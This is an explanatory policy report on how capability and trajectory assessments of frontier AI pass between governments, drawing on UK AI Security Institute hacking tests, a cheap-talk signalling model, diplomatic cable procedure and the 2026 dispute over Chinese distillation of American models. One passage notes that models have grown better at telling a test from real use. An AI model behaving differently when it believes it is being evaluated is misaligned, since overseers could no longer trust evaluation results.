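# How governments, AI companies and scientists tell foreign governments what AI can do

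## What is conveyed, by whom and to whom

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean government figures of 59 notable AI models from 2025 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Other governments therefore learn largely from abroad what the leading systems can do and how fast they are improving, and the United States and China each have to learn this about the other's systems. Diplomats, intelligence services, government testing bodies, companies and scientists supply this information, some of it publicly and some privately. A channel is any route by which this information passes from a sender in one country to a government in another.

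A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. New frontier models appear every few months, so an assessment can go out of date while officials are still passing it on.

### Capability and trajectory

A capability assessment is a judgement, backed by tests or other evidence, of what an AI system can do now. A trajectory assessment is a judgement of how fast AI capabilities are improving and what they will be at a later date. The two often appear in the same briefing, but they are based on different evidence and are prone to different errors.

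The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what AI models can do, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. This capability assessment describes attacks on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, from the American company OpenAI, broke into the network without human help in every run that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer of the two Astra models typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing.

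In this test, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A foreign official who hears only that AI can now break into a well-protected company, and not these conditions, gets a less accurate account of what AISI found.

For a trajectory assessment, take AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then calculated, for each model, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This is the model's time horizon. Finally it fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, so that

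horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI put *d* at 8. In February 2026 it put *d* at 4.7. For anyone planning ahead, the gap between those two numbers is large. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in autumn 2025, had a horizon of about 16 minutes. Two years of growth from there gives roughly two hours if *d* is 8, and roughly nine hours if *d* is 4.7.

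Progress outpaced even the faster curve. By spring 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was completing the six longest tasks in the set, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and it warned that its curve "is not a future prediction". The warning is fair, but a prediction is the part of a trajectory assessment that a foreign government would most like to have.

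### What the evidence is, and how long it lasts

Capability assessments draw mainly on benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries to find what a model can be made to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the science for governments, lists the weaknesses of such tests. Developers may have trained a model on a benchmark's questions, which inflates the model's score. Models have become better at telling a test from real use. Results also depend heavily on how the tester prompts the model, so it is hard to show that a model *cannot* do something.

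Trajectory assessments add forecasts and trends in computing power. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, Bengio and colleagues report, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,000. Computing power is only an input, however, and predicting from it what a model will be able to do takes judgement, so forecasters differ. In one pilot study that the report cites, AI forecasting specialists gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%.

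If testers show that a model can do something, that finding holds for as long as the model exists. But a finding that no model can yet do it may no longer be true after the next release, and a government relies on this kind of finding when it decides whether it can safely wait.

Recent experience suggests that assessments of AI capability stay current for months. In April 2026 AISI judged Mythos Preview at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. An early version of the model failed to beat one of AISI's two test networks, but a newer version soon beat both, so an assessment can go out of date even if it names the model. By December AISI was reporting success against a hardened network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to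 hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported.

Tests of AI capabilities also become outdated. The American research non-profit METR publishes time horizons for software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the tasks are too short for the newest models. Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it skips some major releases. Reports that many countries prepare together take even longer, and Bengio and colleagues describe their own survey as a static snapshot of a rapidly moving field.

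### Who knows about unreleased models

AI companies know the most about what AI can do, because they build and use models that nobody outside has seen. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, both companies have models far stronger than the ones they sell. A foreign government that studies only public products is therefore studying models weaker than the best that exist, and it has no good way of telling how much weaker.

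The US government knows part of what the companies know. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) explains that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The order describes participation as voluntary. Because the examination comes before a release, a company need not submit a model that it keeps for its own use. In China, companies must file public-facing generative AI services with the internet regulator and submit a security assessment, so the Chinese government also learns something about its own companies' models early. How much it learns about the models they do not release is not publicly known.

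The US government also influences who gets access to new AI models, even among close allies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the White House asked both companies not to give new models to the UK's AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI.

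AISI stood to lose pre-release access, meaning permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it. It still had some in November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra days before OpenAI launched it. But few governments have any. The rest can use public products with their safeguards on, or download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, that lag means the open-weight model could handle tasks roughly a half to a third as long. The true gap is probably wider, because progress has been faster than that doubling time implies and the comparison leaves out anything the companies have not released.

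Companies have a commercial reason to keep access narrow, as well as a security one. Anyone who can put enough questions to a frontier model can train a cheaper imitation on its answers, a practice called distillation. The access that would let a foreign government check a company's claims could therefore also let a competitor copy its work.

### Senders and receivers

Foreign ministries send assessments but seldom produce them. They rely on other parts of government for the content, and often on science offices and science attachés, the embassy officials who report on science and technology and represent their country in both. Intelligence agencies collect information that others want to keep secret and share some of it with partners, most closely within the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Testing institutes such as AISI and the US Center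 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests on models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of such tests, lists a shared understanding among governments as one of its aims.

Companies have the best evidence of what AI can do and the most obvious interest in how that evidence is received. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security* that the security community needs better information from AI laboratories, much as nuclear deterrence theory needed technical input from nuclear scientists. They are probably right, although their paper comes from OpenAI, which would supply some of that information. Scientists have less access but a wider audience. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to advise on the survey by Bengio and colleagues.

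An ally that receives assessments needs them mostly for defence. It has to protect its networks against the next generation of models, and it buys equipment that has to last for decades. Pruet and colleagues give the example of missile submarines, which deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find. In a hypothetical scenario, AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold by 2030. By the time the last submarine in a planned American class of twelve first went to sea, the science of detection would already have passed the level planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service. A defence ministry would therefore ask how AI is likely to develop as well as what models can do today.

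A middle power is an advanced or influential country that does not itself lead in frontier AI. Its most pressing decisions are whose models to use in hospitals and power grids, what to build at home, and what to do if a supplier cuts it off. Brookings recounts one such cut-off in June 2026, when a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. A middle power needs to know how much better the restricted models are than the ones it could run for itself, because that difference is what it would lose in a cut-off.

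A rival wants to know whether the other side's lead is large enough to be decisive, and whether it will last. A rival that overestimates the lead may race or take risks to avoid falling behind, and one that underestimates it may see no reason to negotiate. A rival also has the most reason to suspect the sender of bluffing. These types of receiver overlap. Japan and South Korea are both American allies and middle powers, and they need the information for both purposes.

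### From production to action

An assessment must go through the same six steps to have any effect, whatever the channel. Someone must produce it, clear it for release, deliver it and explain it. The receiving government must then check it and act on it.

Production can be slow even when the testing is quick. AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy and four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The next step is clearance, which means deciding what may be released. A company protects its trade secrets, an intelligence agency protects its sources, and a testing institute has to avoid publishing instructions for attackers. The GPT-6.2 Astra results were published 18 days after testing ended, when the model had been on sale for about two weeks.

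The sender may simply post a document online. A more formal method is a demarche, a message that a government instructs its diplomats to deliver to a host government. The U.S. Department of State's *Good Offices and Demarches* (2012) lists the usual purposes as persuading, informing and gathering information, with protest as a further use. ADST's *demarching orders* (2013), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, describes how the capital sends instructions to the embassy and a diplomat then takes the message to the host government, normally to the relevant office of the foreign ministry but in extreme cases to the minister or head of state. Officials and private experts also share assessments in conversation. Diplomats call these talks track 1 when officials talk to officials, track 2 when only private experts take part, and track 1.5 when both meet.

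It is easy to convey a result without explaining it. A diplomat can deliver a page of talking points about time horizons without being able to answer questions about them. An official who reads that a model has an eight-hour time horizon may well conclude that it can work alone for eight hours, or that it can do a day of anyone's job. METR rejects both readings. The figure describes how difficult a task is for a human expert new to the project, and the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and computer security.

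The governments that most need to check claims about AI capabilities find it hardest to do so. To repeat the Zero Energy result, a foreign ministry's experts would need a comparable network and a version of the model without its safeguards, and OpenAI does not offer that version to the public. They can instead test an open-weight model to learn roughly what the most advanced models could do some months ago. Otherwise, they have to decide how much to trust AISI.

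The last step is for the receiver to act, such as by repairing its networks, changing what it buys, writing a rule or opening a negotiation. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The testers were part of the same government, so the centre could question them directly. A foreign ministry with the same document has to find someone who can interpret it, and then persuade ministers who may not believe it even when it is correct.

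## Why a correct assessment may not be believed

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *The Awareness Gap* in June 2025 that most governments outside the United States and China badly underestimate how far AI will go and how soon. He reasons that a government that expected AI to remake its economy within a few years would now be securing chips, electricity and access to models, and would make concessions elsewhere to get them. He sees hardly any government doing so.

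He worries that a country reacting late may accept Chinese infrastructure on terms that tie it to Chinese suppliers. It may try to slow AI down, for instance by withholding a part of the chip supply chain that it controls. Or it may lose jobs to AI and be unable to tax the companies that profit, because they are abroad.

Hearing more from AI companies may not help. Leicht writes that many European policymakers report becoming warier of grand claims about progress after visits from the heads of these companies, because they suspected a sales pitch. This is plausible but anecdotal, since he doesn't name the policymakers or say how many there were. His evidence that governments were inattentive is easier to check, because much of it concerns a single American rule.

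### The chip tiers

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published its AI diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers by how many advanced AI chips they could import. Close allies faced no limits, a middle tier that included India, Poland and Switzerland got quotas, and countries such as China and Russia faced the strictest limits. A country's tier would affect whether it could ever build or run AI on a large scale. Leicht expected negotiation and outrage but saw "no meaningful public reaction".

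European officials, at least, protested against the US rule on AI chip exports. Poland's deputy digital minister, Standerski (2025), gave parliament a dated list of protests. Polish officials complained to the US embassy the day after the rule came out, and the deputy foreign minister raised it with the ambassador a day later. By 16 January the European Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, had telephoned the US commerce secretary. The Commission also objected publicly in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The three Baltic foreign ministers objected too, in a statement that the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) announced a debate on the rule, which restricted 17 of the EU's 27 members.

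Most of these complaints were about fairness and standing. The Commission called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) quotes Poland's president regretting that his country was not among America's most trusted allies. It also quotes Piotr Sankowski, a Warsaw professor, who took the quotas to mean that middle-tier countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence. Leicht wanted this kind of reading from ministers, but it was rare.

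A government might also have stayed calm for ordinary reasons. Poland was using less than 10% of its new quota, according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025). In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) expected no noticeable effect in the short term and possible harm in the long term. Standerski pointed out that a new administration might change the rules entirely. The Trump administration dropped the rule that spring, so governments that had waited lost little. Tom's Hardware reported that a draft replacement disappeared from the regulatory register in March 2026.

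The tiers are better evidence of a failure to explain. The United States was restricting chip sales to friendly countries, which costs American companies money, presumably because officials expected the chips to matter a great deal. The rule therefore implied some assessment of where AI was heading. But when Polish officials asked why their country was in the middle tier, the Americans they met could not tell them. Standerski's ministry knew of no consultation beforehand. Without an explanation, Polish politicians took the rule as a slight.

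Leicht's exception is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which saw that it had money for chips and energy to run them, and talked the Trump administration into changing the rules. In 2025 he called this the only semi-public case of a middle power practising serious AI geopolitics. A year later he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the deal had been an "uphill battle" in which the UAE could not ask for much. The UAE clearly paid attention, but most middle powers lack its combination of cash and spare energy, so their failure to strike a similar deal is weak evidence of what they believed.

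### From the Delhi summit to Mythos

Just before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Leicht wrote in *What AI Summits Are For* that many middle powers were "slowly getting there". He was more pessimistic afterwards, reporting in *The Delhi Gap* that most of the world seemed to believe that the best models would soon stop improving much and that adequate domestic AI would be enough for nearly every purpose. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted a similar mismatch between company executives, who spoke of artificial general intelligence arriving soon, and the summit's declaration, which did not mention frontier AI.

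Leicht thought middle powers would explain their doubts by pointing out that the companies want customers and that the US government wants market share and the leverage that comes with it. He accepted that these incentives exist but denied that they made the companies wrong. AISI's tests later in 2026 support him on the second point, since they showed no sign of a plateau in capabilities. He also predicted that listeners would keep interpreting insiders' reports of capabilities to fit what they already believed, and that only real effects, such as accidents or economic disruption, would change their minds.

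Six weeks later, a report of what an AI model could do did change minds. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly American, and over 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Farrell (2026) wrote in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that within two weeks it was mostly accepted in the European debate that large-scale risks from AI had arrived and would get worse. On 4 May the euro area's finance ministers discussed the model in Brussels. The Next Web reported that no European government had access to it at the time. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) quotes Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, who wanted European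 companies to get access so they could protect themselves.

This is evidence against Leicht's prediction, but weaker evidence against his diagnosis. The ministers acted on a claim about hacking, which is a capability assessment. Nobody asked them to accept a forecast about the economy or to spend billions because of it. Asking for access also required little of them, so it would have been sensible even for a minister who thought Anthropic's claim had only a one-in-five chance of being true.

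The Mythos announcement also had support that a chief executive's visit usually lacks. Anthropic was declining to sell the model to most customers, and AISI had tested it. OpenAI then restricted a model of reportedly similar ability. Leicht wrote in *Cut Off* that this ended hopes that Anthropic's caution was a fluke or marketing. Suspicion remained, and there was some reason for it. Chatham House noted in June that Anthropic had just announced plans to sell shares to the public.

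Leicht's prediction held up better that same month, when the US directive led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for everyone. Euronews (2026) collected reactions from European politicians, including Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who called the shutdown a wake-up call. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Within days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) proposed ways to make Europe more autonomous. People were responding to a real effect, but they learned from it that a foreign supplier can cut them off, and someone can believe that and still think AI progress is about to stall.

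### How much an interested sender can convey

Policymakers who grow warier after a visit from a chief executive may be reacting reasonably. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out a standard economic model in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver who wants something slightly different. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning that the sender incurs no penalty for any message, true or false, and the receiver cannot check it.

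In the simplest version, the truth is a number *t* between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Let 0 stand for AI that will barely affect the receiving country in the next five years, and 1 for AI that will transform it. The sender knows *t*. The receiver hears a message, forms an estimate *y* and acts on it. Each side then suffers a loss:

receiver's loss = (*y* − *t*)²

sender's loss = (*y* − *t* − *b*)²

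The receiver wants an accurate estimate, and minds one large error more than several small ones. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate by exactly *b*, the sender's bias. Both sides know *b*.

A receiver cannot trust a precise figure from a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be too high. Suppose the sender wants it to be too high by *b* = 0.05. If the receiver takes every number at face value, a sender who knows that the truth is 0.50 will report 0.55. If the receiver expects this and subtracts 0.05, the sender will add 0.10 instead, and each further correction will lead to a larger exaggeration.

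Rough statements can survive, however. Suppose that the sender reveals only which of *N* ranges the truth lies in. A receiver who believes this will choose the middle of the range, because that makes the expected loss as small as possible. Now take two neighbouring ranges, one from *p* to *q* and the next from *q* to *r*. If the truth is exactly *q*, the sender must have no preference between the two messages, or else senders with nearby values would have a reason to lie. The estimate that this sender would like best, *q* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

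*q* + *b* = ½ × [(*p* + *q*)/2 + (*q* + *r*)/2]

which rearranges to

*r* − *q* = (*q* − *p*) + 4*b*

Each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width *w*, the widths of all *N* ranges add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total has to equal 1. Since *w* must be more than zero, *N* ranges fit only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

The largest *N* that satisfies this is the greatest number of different messages that the receiver can believe. For *b* = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2, so the limit is three messages. The lowest range has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each of the others is 0.2 wider than the one before.

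| Message | Truth lies between | Width of range | Receiver's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 and 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middle" | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

For *b* = 0.3, even two ranges give 1.2, which is too high, so only one range is possible. The receiver learns nothing and chooses 0.5 whatever the sender says. The same happens at any bias of 0.25 or more.

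The highest claim is the vaguest because the sender is always tempted to exaggerate. "Low" covers about an eighth of the scale and "high" covers more than half. A sensible receiver who hears "high" will act on 0.73, which is considerably too low if the truth is 0.95 and too high if the truth is 0.5. In the model, the receiver is right on average, but governments will underestimate AI when its progress is extreme, even if nobody is careless. Leicht believes we are in that situation.

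Vague messages also leave the sender worse off. If a sender with a bias of 0.05 could commit to reporting the exact truth, its average loss would be 0.0025. With the three vague messages, its average loss is about 0.018, seven times as much. A company with something remarkable and true to report therefore has good reason to want an outsider to check it.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that one possible outcome is always that the receiver ignores every message, and that sometimes this is the only possible outcome. This happens, for example, when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. In an example from another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, an employer asks job applicants about their ability, and all of them claim to be good. A company that wants to sell its model to every ministry, however much the model would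 help, is in much the same position.

The model is a simplification, because real receivers have to guess the sender's bias and AI capability is not a single number. Its result that high claims are vaguer also assumes that the sender knows the truth from the start. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), the sender first chooses what to spend resources finding out, and high claims can then be more precise than low ones. This is a serious qualification, because AI developers do choose which tests to run. Still, it seems likely that senders can generally convey less through talk alone when the conflict of interest is larger.

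### Evidence that the receiver can check

The outcome is different if the sender can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this case to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981. They found that, under certain conditions, the receiver learns everything.

Suppose each developer has a test score between 0 and 1 that anyone can verify, and wants to look as strong as possible. If those with scores below 0.5 stay silent, the receiver will assume that a silent developer scored 0.25, the average of that group. A developer with 0.4 then does better by publishing. Once everyone above 0.25 has published, the average among the rest drops to 0.125, so a developer with 0.2 also has reason to publish. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain. The receiver should therefore treat silence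 as a sign of the result the sender would least like to report. Silence suggests a low score if the company is trying to sell a model, but a high score if the test measures dangerous abilities and the company is trying to avoid regulation.

The argument breaks down if the receiver cannot tell whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer never ran the test. The receiver then has to allow for the possibility that a silent developer has no result to report. The same steps now show that developers with scores below about 0.41 can stay silent, and the receiver will estimate their score at 0.41 because it cannot tell them apart from developers that never ran the test. Foreign governments are usually in the receiver's position here, because they do not know which tests a company has run on its unreleased models.

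The drawbacks of publishing can also keep developers silent. If they matter as much to a developer as a drop of 0.2 in the receiver's estimate, developers with scores below 0.4 will not publish, and if they matter as much as a drop of 0.5, nobody will. In AI, these drawbacks probably grow with capability. A detailed demonstration of a strong hacking model may help attackers, and giving outsiders access to the model makes it easier to distill. Developers of the most capable models can therefore stay silent too, and a government that takes silence as a sign of weakness could be badly wrong.

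### What makes a claim more believable

The most direct remedy is for the receiving government to check the claim with its own tests. These can be simple. A government that has watched a model find flaws in one of its own systems no longer has to wonder about the developer's motives. But testing requires access to the model, which the sender often controls. In May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European governments and banks had no way to test their defences against Mythos.

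Failing that, a receiver can compare senders. Averaging two reports with independent errors of similar size makes the typical error about 30% smaller than in either report alone, but it does not reduce a bias they share. Ten briefings that all rely on one company's published results amount to one source of evidence. Agreement between a seller and a sceptic is much stronger evidence, because they want the receiver to believe different things.

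Leicht suggested in 2025 that American or British foreign and security officials might be listened to where companies are not. By February 2026 he was describing the US government as a seller too, and in May he expected it to use access to models as leverage in unrelated disputes. His suggestion is therefore stronger for British officials than for American ones. He now puts more hope in middle powers telling each other what has worked for them. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that countries such as South Korea and Singapore, which have technical skill and ties to both the United States and China, could gain influence by certifying and auditing AI where the two great powers cannot verify each other's capabilities. This would help only if the certifiers had real access to the models, which few middle powers have.

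A record of accuracy also helps, because a sender who expects to be around next year will be believed less then if it exaggerates today. Such a record is hard to build for AI. A tester can be right about many models without showing that it can judge where AI is heading, which takes forecasts that could turn out wrong. AISI does not present its trend line as a forecast, so foreign officials have fewer predictions to check. Even a good source may not be believed. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European governments doubted American warnings that proved correct.

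Receivers also tend to trust a message that goes against the sender's interest. If a company reports that its new model failed a test, there is little reason to doubt it. Warnings of danger are harder to judge. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release gives up sales today, but it also advertises the model to investors and future customers. The company's later actions are more informative than its press release, because holding the model back for months means losing revenue.

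### What a receiver without technical staff can do

When a ministry receives a sound assessment but has nobody who can test a model, it can still ask who produced the evidence, what they stand to gain, and under what conditions the results were obtained. It can ask a university or a friendly government for a second opinion. It can also take steps that would be worthwhile even if the assessment turned out to be exaggerated, such as repairing old systems or writing contracts that let it change suppliers. The finance ministers' request for access to Mythos was such a step.

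A ministry without technical staff cannot tell a sound assessment from a well-presented bad one, so even published evidence gives it no more reason to believe a claim than a bare assertion would. It will struggle to work out what a result on a British test network means for its own tax authority or hospitals, and it may not notice when a finding is out of date. A few people who can run an open-weight model and read a test report critically would help with all of this, and they would cost very little compared with what is at stake in the decisions that depend on them.

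Those decisions become harder once a government accepts that AI is advancing quickly. Leicht thinks the central mistake of middle powers that take AI seriously is trying to build a frontier model at home, though he is describing the natural response. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that a competitive project would cost a coalition of countries about $500 billion over four years. When American models became unavailable in June, Mistral, the leading European developer, was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, less than 1% of that amount.

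Leicht would rather see middle powers host data centres for American companies, in return for guaranteed access to their best models, than back national developers. He has long advocated American AI exports, so readers may want to discount his advice a little. But a ministry needs technical judgement for either course, because it has to know what the access is worth or whether the national developer is catching up. Leicht fears that a government which has put a few hundred million into a national developer will keep hearing that all is well, and will take another year or two to find out otherwise. The developer has every reason to sound confident, and a ministry that cannot test the developer's model can check its claims no better than it could check claims about foreign models.

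## Embassies, formal messages and national science offices

Foreign embassies talk to a country's diplomats even when its ministries have nobody who can test an AI model. According to a State Department manual (2025), all official contact between the US government and a foreign government ordinarily goes through a diplomatic mission. The United States can therefore tell almost any government about AI, including those in capitals where no AI company has an office. But most embassy staff are generalists, and officials in Washington write the formal messages they deliver.

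### From Washington to the foreign ministry

*Using Diplomatic Notes* (2007), a chapter of the State Department's staff handbook, explains how to make a demarche, a formal presentation of one government's views or wishes to another. Any US agency may supply the content, but only the State Department may instruct an embassy to deliver it. If the Commerce Department emails an embassy a warning about a new model, the embassy should normally wait for the State Department's instructions before delivering it.

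The department sends the instruction as a cable, an official telegram now sent electronically. The cable should give the objective, the arguments for the American position, likely counter-arguments with rebuttals, and some background on pitfalls. It should also include suggested talking points and directions about any paper to leave behind. Diplomats often leave a "non-paper", a written version of what they have just said.

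This format suits a position better than an assessment. The handbook has no instruction to state the evidence, how confident the sender is, or when the information is likely to go out of date. A careful drafter could include all of this as background, or attach a test report, on their own initiative.

The drafter must then get clearance from the other offices and agencies concerned, including at least the office that handles the receiving country. The State Department's *How to Use Telegrams* (2007) also requires the senior watch officer in the department's operations centre to approve cables to all diplomatic and consular posts, and the secretary of state's staff to clear any cable that the White House has cleared.

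An official can clear a cable without reading it. The rules allow officials to clear only the substance, or to clear the cable by telephone without seeing the text, as long as the drafter notes this on the cable. This may do little harm when the subject is a vote at the United Nations, but it is riskier for a claim about what an AI model can do, because leaving out a few words can make a break-in on an undefended test network sound like a threat to every company.

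The embassy should then deliver the message as soon as possible. Unless Washington specifies a rank, the embassy decides who delivers it and who receives it, so the same text may reach a minister in one capital and a junior official in another. The embassy can usually reword the talking points to suit local conditions. This helps make the message persuasive, but a diplomat who doesn't know which words in a technical statement matter may drop important ones.

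Afterwards the embassy sends home a cable with the name and title of the person who received the message, their response and any follow-up that either side needs. If the host official asked which benchmark the Americans had in mind and the diplomat didn't know, the embassy can report only the question.

### The cable of 24 April 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer might have as many, so a single account may not have looked suspicious. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to members of Congress.

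The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He addressed it to the heads of US departments and agencies, as Asia Times noted, and named no companies.

A day later the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes parts of it. The department told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their foreign counterparts. The stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to prepare for further American outreach. Unlike Kratsios, the department named DeepSeek, Moonshot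 AI and MiniMax.

The department sent Beijing a separate demarche, whose text is not public. It had good reason to write two messages, because in most capitals the Americans were talking to possible users of Chinese models, but in Beijing to the government of the companies they were accusing.

China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that the allegations were groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. It had also rejected the White House's accusations earlier that week, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. In the summer, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build its new Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s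 Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

No other government is known to have replied to the cable publicly. We can infer little about its effect from this, because replies to a demarche normally go into confidential reports, and a country that trades with both powers has reason to keep quiet. A ban on DeepSeek would not prove that the cable had worked either, because many Western and some Asian governments had already barred officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy.

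### How much of it was assessment

The passages that Reuters quoted mix several kinds of claim, and a host government could check some of them much more easily than others.

| Claim in the cable | Kind of claim | Could a host government check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies secretly distilled American models | Accusation about conduct | Hardly, because the American companies hold the account records |
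| The resulting models look comparable on some benchmarks but lack the originals' full performance | Capability assessment | Partly, by trying both kinds of model on its own tasks |
| The campaigns strip out security protections | Assessment of safeguards | Partly, by asking a downloaded model for help with crimes |
| The campaigns undo mechanisms that keep models neutral and truthful | Part assessment, part political judgement | Partly, though people disagree about what is neutral |
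| Using the resulting models is risky | Advice | Only by judging the other claims and its own needs |

The claim about performance is the most useful one for a government choosing a model. Benchmark scores can overstate a cheap model's performance, so a ministry that relies on them alone may be disappointed. But the quoted passages cite no tests and don't estimate how large the overstatement is.

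DeepSeek was more specific than the American talking points. On the day of the cable, it released a preview of its V4 model, and its technical report put V4 about three to six months behind the best models (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). DeepSeek has its own interests, but here it was admitting a weakness. AISI later estimated a similar lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight model on hacking tasks. Either estimate would probably be more useful than the talking points to a ministry deciding whether a cheap model is good enough for translating forms.

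The cable's assessment appears to have come almost word for word from the White House. Kratsios had written that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", and the State Department used nearly the same phrase. The line about stripping out security protocols also matches the memorandum, which ASIS International quoted. The two documents were a day apart, so technical staff probably did not add much evidence. A foreign official who read the memorandum on Thursday and heard the demarche the next week got both assessments from the same source.

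The evidence behind the accusation was also limited at that point. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions against the Chinese laboratories, but concedes that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies those laboratories had targeted. The public record did not show how much any one Chinese laboratory depended on distillation. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in a joint advisory, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

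Kratsios also made something like a trajectory assessment when he argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Less than three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it. If he was right, distillation was still working well in July. Detection may yet improve, but a government that had concluded from his argument that Chinese models would soon fall behind would have been poorly prepared for K3.

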